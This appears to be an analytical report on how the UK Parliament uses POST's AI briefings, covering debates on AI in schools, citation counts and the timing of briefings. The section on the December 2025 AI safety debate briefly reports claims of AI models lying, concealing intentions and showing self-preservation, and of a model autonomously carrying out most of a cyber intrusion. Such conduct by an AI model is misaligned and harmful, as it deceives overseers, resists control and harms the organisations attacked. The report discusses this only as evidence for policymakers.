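- It calls the government's testing body the AI Security Institute in one place and the AI Safety Institute in another. Ministers changed the name from Safety to Security in February 2025, so a reader could think that there are two institutes.
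- It dates the "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation to February 2024. The white paper came out in March 2023, and February 2024 was the date of the response to the consultation on it. Both came from the Conservative government that lost office in July 2024, which POST doesn't mention.
- It puts data centres at 1.5% of global energy consumption. The International Energy Agency's estimate of about 1.5% is for electricity, which is only around a fifth of final energy use.

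The first three are basic facts about Parliament and government, which POST should know best. Murphy wrote RR99 inside Parliament with Varuna De Silva, an academic placed there to advise on AI, and Sarah Bunn, who heads its science, digital and technology hub, but the briefing still contained errors.

The passage on frontier AI is only about a paragraph long. POST quotes the National Cyber Security Centre's judgement that AI will "almost certainly" keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective. It then cites the AI Security Institute's April evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. The institute found that the model could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". POST adds that this finding prompted two government departments to write an open letter to business leaders.

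The briefing is about defence, but it leaves out the model's defensive use. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations so that they could use it to secure their software. On 9 June, the day after POST published RR99, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. POST could not have reported the release in advance, but it could have explained that access to such models was restricted and might soon widen.

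## AI in schools and the use of POST's work in Parliament, 2025 to 2026

On 8 July 2025 MPs debated generative AI in schools in Westminster Hall, where a minister replies but members do not vote on policy. Three mentioned POST, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record. A fourth seems to have used POST's work without saying so. Nobody named a Rapid Response, and the only general one on AI at the time, RR15, does not cover schools.

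Helen Hayes, the Labour chair of the Education Committee, cited POST twice to support her call for clear guidance from the Department for Education, training for teachers and parents, and safeguards against over-reliance on AI. She said POST had warned that AI tools, if misused, could make students passive recipients of unreliable and biased content and let them avoid the mental struggle needed to learn deeply. She then cited a POST "briefing on AI and wellbeing" for the point that vulnerable children may gain most from AI but are also most exposed to its harms.

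Hayes gave no titles. Her source may have been "Artificial intelligence: education and impacts on children and young people", a horizon-scanning article dated 7 October 2024 on POST's page listing Ben Smith's work. The February 2025 POSTnote *Children's wellbeing in schools* is a less likely source for the second point because it is about wellbeing in general.

Zöe Franklin, for the Liberal Democrats, told MPs that POST research "indicates" that heavy dependence on AI "could lead to the erosion of teaching, writing and reasoning skills". The words come from POSTnote 712, *Use of artificial intelligence in education delivery and assessment* (Felix and Webb, 2024), which reports this as a concern raised by stakeholders. Franklin didn't mention the stakeholders and presented their concern as a finding of POST's research.

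The POSTnote was also almost 18 months old. Felix and Webb described AI in education as at an early, experimental stage, and reported a November 2023 survey in which 42% of teachers had used AI for school work at least once. Franklin cited a newer figure showing that 60% of teachers were actively using generative AI.

Neil O'Brien, the Conservative spokesman, said the debate built on important work by POST and by Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, but he didn't mention any findings.

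Afzal Khan, a Labour MP, probably used POSTnote 712 without crediting it. He said that large language models are liable to produce "inappropriate, biased or factually incorrect outputs", which is almost word for word a sentence in the POSTnote. Felix and Webb wrote that sentence about workload, because teachers may have to check what a model produces, which reduces the time it saves them. Khan used it to call for statutory regulation. Damian Hinds, the Conservative who had opened the debate, agreed about the risk but not necessarily about the need for statutory regulation.

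The minister, Stephen Morgan, did not mention POST in reply. He listed work already under way, including a board to help schools choose products, and trials to measure the products' effect on workload and results.

### What the usage figures count

Bennett reports that 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings cited POST research between January and July 2025, and uses the schools debate to show why this is an underestimate. The debate counts once, although three members mentioned POST and Hayes did so twice. The count would also leave out Khan's intervention, a private meeting in which a member relied on a briefing, or a question put to POST in confidence.

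A count of citations can also make POST look more influential than it is. O'Brien's compliment counts as much as a committee report built on POST's evidence. Some of the 54 citations are in briefings by the parliamentary libraries, one of which belongs to the same Commons department as POST. These briefings may well pass POST's findings on to members, but they show only that colleagues read POST's work, which is less surprising than a busy MP reading it.

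POST's website had more than 190,000 views in the first six months of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. Anyone can read the site, so the figure includes students, journalists and officials as well as members. Bennett also counts 112 citations of POST's work outside Parliament, in government papers, the press and scientific journals.

These figures cover all POST research, and Bennett doesn't divide them by series or subject, so none of them can be attributed to Rapid Responses. They also predate most of the AI briefings, because RR94, RR97, RR99, RR106 and RR109 date from 2026.

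### Deciding, thinking and arguing

Counting does not show what members do with evidence. Bennett describes a 2023 review by Ouimet and colleagues of research on how legislatures use evidence. In the review, a use is instrumental if it helps people make a decision, conceptual if it helps them think about an issue, and symbolic if it serves a strategic or political aim.

Bennett's examples can be sorted this way, though he does not do so. POST's work has helped committees decide which inquiries to run, an instrumental use for which he cites the House of Lords Liaison Committee's plans for 2025. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee made conceptual use of a POST briefing to define terms in its inquiry into the future of news. Committees also quote POST in their recommendations to strengthen their case to ministers, which is at least partly symbolic use.

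Franklin's quotation also looks symbolic. It came before a list of Liberal Democrat policies, including a regulator for AI across all sectors, and POST's name gave authority to a concern that supported those policies. This is not improper, since members are in Parliament to argue, but Franklin could have kept the attribution to stakeholders without weakening the argument much.

Hayes's use of POST's work is harder to classify. She cited it to support a case she was making, but seven months later her committee opened an inquiry that covered critical thinking and inequality, two of the concerns in her speech. POST's work may have helped her decide what to examine, or it may equally have confirmed what she already thought; the transcript doesn't show which.

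The same difficulty affects the most common use Bennett reports, in which committees take facts and figures from POST to support their conclusions. This use is instrumental if members read the evidence before reaching those conclusions and symbolic if they looked for it afterwards, but a published report would look the same in both cases.

### The AI safety debate, December 2025

On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety. He defined the subject as the possibility of AI systems directly harming or killing people, through weapons, cyber attacks, biological threats or escape from human control. He thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, and encouraged all MPs to read the briefing the group had sent them. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), nobody in the debate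 mentioned POST, including Chi Onwurah, who sits on its board and spoke several times.

Mohamed did use Parliament's own research on another point, citing a House of Commons Library briefing that data centres consume 2.5% of Britain's electricity. Other members used outside evidence. Anneliese Dodds cited a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Emily Darlington cited the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity, and Ben Lake cited Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

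POST had offered members little on the main subject. Neither RR15 nor POSTbrief 57 explains how AI might threaten human survival, so a member who wanted an impartial alternative to PauseAI's briefing could not have found one in either.

Members also disagreed about what the technology could do. Mohamed cited Anthropic's report of a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, in which Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the intrusion by itself. About half an hour later, the Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley said, "Today's technology takes a question and gives us an answer." This fairly described the first ChatGPT, but not a system that can carry out most of an attack. POST could have corrected the description without taking a side on regulation.

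Mohamed's examples of deception also needed explanation. He described models that had lied to people, concealed their intentions and shown the beginnings of self-preservation, but said little about how researchers had set up the tests. How worried members should be and what they might ask companies to test depend on whether a model deceives people during ordinary work or only after researchers have given it a goal and a reason to hide something. Campaigners can explain this accurately, but they want a particular outcome, so members who disagree with them may also discount their evidence.

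Mohamed asked for an AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not give a date for legislation and said existing rules should govern most AI at the point of use.

### "What impact does AI have on children's learning in schools?"

POST published RR109, another briefing on schools, on 27 August 2026. Sandra Leaton Gray, a professor at the UCL Institute of Education, wrote it, and Bennett was the parliamentary lead. As with RR106, POST lists no interviewees or reviewers.

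The best-supported benefit is feedback. POST reports that generative tools such as ChatGPT can improve engagement in lessons and some aspects of literacy, particularly writing and language learning, when teachers use them for feedback and personalised instruction. The results vary with pupils' age, the subject and how teachers use the tools. POST doesn't give the size of any improvement, so members can't tell whether it is large or barely noticeable.

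It is also unclear how much of the improvement is learning. Suppose a pupil writes an essay, gets comments from a chatbot and writes a better second draft. The pupil may have learned to write better, or may only have followed the chatbot's instructions. To find out, researchers could ask the pupil to write another essay months later without the chatbot, and compare it with essays by similar pupils who had a teacher's comments. POST says the main gap in the evidence is the lack of long-term studies that can make this distinction.

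That gap will be hard to fill because, as Hinds pointed out in the July 2025 debate, companies change their products too quickly for randomised trials to establish which are good. A three-year study of one chatbot might report on a version schools no longer used. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing ways of using AI, such as giving hints or answers, because those will outlast any single product. POST asks policymakers what long-term research they need but doesn't raise this difficulty.

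The same lack of evidence limits what POST can conclude about thinking skills. Children strengthen reasoning and self-control by repeatedly working on difficult tasks. If they let AI do the difficult part, which researchers call cognitive offloading, they may get less practice. POST writes that nobody has yet established whether AI increases cognitive offloading in education. It also reports studies suggesting that AI can encourage reflection when teachers use it for questioning and redrafting, and that pupils may learn more if they have to challenge its answers.

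RR109 would have been useful in the July 2025 debate. Franklin told MPs about an MIT Media Lab study, not yet peer reviewed, in which people who wrote with ChatGPT showed lower brain activity, and O'Brien repeated the finding. The participants were adults. POST finds no robust evidence linking AI use with children's neurological development, and hardly anyone has studied the question in children. Members should therefore be equally cautious about applying the MIT result to schools and about assuming that AI is harmless.

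The only figure RR109 gives for the amount of research comes from a review of 45 studies of school-aged children. The review found that lessons about AI can improve pupils' understanding of how AI systems work, though most of the studies were short and small. This is evidence about AI as a school subject, and it does not show whether pupils learn history or mathematics better with a chatbot, which most readers would expect from the title. POST makes this distinction in its passage on computing, but the summary mentions AI literacy alongside the other effects, so a hurried reader could easily think that the 45 studies support AI as a teaching tool.

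POST writes that AI appears more likely to "amplify established teaching practices, good and bad" than to change them fundamentally. This conclusion goes further than the evidence POST gives for it, which is international guidance about the importance of good teaching. The guidance is advice on how schools should use AI, and cannot show what will happen when they do.

POST finds that AI could narrow or widen the gaps between pupils. No result could contradict this, so the finding's value depends on the reasons given for each possibility. POST explains well how gaps might widen. Poorer pupils may have less access to good tools, schools differ in equipment and staff training, and models may work less well for groups that are rare in their training data. POST says much less about how gaps might narrow, apart from tools that help some pupils with special educational needs. Felix and Webb had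 argued in 2024 that an AI tutor is likely to cost less than a human one, so it could give more families the tutoring that richer parents already buy. Members who had seen that argument could ask whether subsidised access would be enough, or whether pupils also need an adult to keep them working.

RR109 ends with six questions for policymakers. They cover long-term research, the balance of benefits and harms, evidence on inequality, access for disadvantaged pupils, support for pupils with special needs or English as a second language, and procurement. The briefing has no information on procurement or on pupils who are learning English, so it doesn't help members answer those parts. None of the questions is about whether schools should keep AI away from some age groups until better evidence exists. That would be a reasonable question for ministers, given so many findings of "limited evidence".

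Much of the July 2025 debate was about exams, homework and teachers' workload, but RR109 does not cover these topics. Members still have to look for them in POSTnote 712, which describes AI as it was in 2023.

### Briefings and the parliamentary timetable

The Education Committee opened its inquiry into AI and educational technology six months before RR109 appeared. Education Business' *New inquiry on technology’s role in education launched* (2026) reported the launch on 26 February. In Computer Weekly's *MPs launch inquiry into use of tech in education*, Hayes said the committee would separate "AI fact from fiction" and named wider inequality as one of the risks. These aims are close to the subject of RR109. POST mentions the inquiry in the briefing's background section but does not say whether it wrote the briefing for the committee.

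The deadline for written evidence was 10 April, according to the Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, and the first hearing was on 7 July. The committee planned to ask at that hearing about young people's job prospects and the current use of AI in teaching. RR109 came too late to help anyone write a submission or to help members prepare for the first witnesses, but it was in time for the 8 September hearing on teaching and exams and the 20 October hearing.

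The other AI briefings vary in how well they fitted parliamentary business:

| Briefing | Published | Relevant business | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR15, AI and society | 2 May 2024 | No single bill or inquiry | Four weeks before Parliament dissolved for the general election |
| RR94, facial recognition | 8 April 2026 | Planned legislation on police use | Ministers were still refining the legal framework in July |
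| RR99, cyber resilience | 8 June 2026 | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Almost seven months after the bill's introduction |
| RR106, facial age estimation | 16 July 2026 | Possible use at the border in 2027 | During Home Office testing, before a decision to use it |
| RR109, AI in schools | 27 August 2026 | Education Committee inquiry | 12 days before the second of three hearings |

RR94 and RR106 had the best timing, because members could still question ministers before the government settled its plans. RR99 was late for the early stages of its bill. Timing depends on whether POST anticipates a subject as well as on how quickly it produces a briefing. A POSTnote usually takes 13 weeks, but POST published its POSTnote on children's wellbeing in February 2025, less than 13 weeks after ministers introduced the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill in December, so it had probably begun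 work before the bill appeared.

It is too early to judge whether RR109 has influenced the Education Committee. Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026) reported evidence that by September school leaders were struggling to respond to the growth of AI. Later that month, the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, said in an interview with Tes (*Helen Hayes*, 2026) that schools "urgently need" an AI framework. She had already asked for clear guidance in July 2025, so she did not take this view from the briefing.

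The committee's inquiry page lists no report yet. It lists RR109's author, Leaton Gray, as a witness on 20 October, which gave members a chance to ask questions in person. If their report relies on that evidence and cites the hearing rather than RR109, the briefing may have helped them without adding to POST's citation count.
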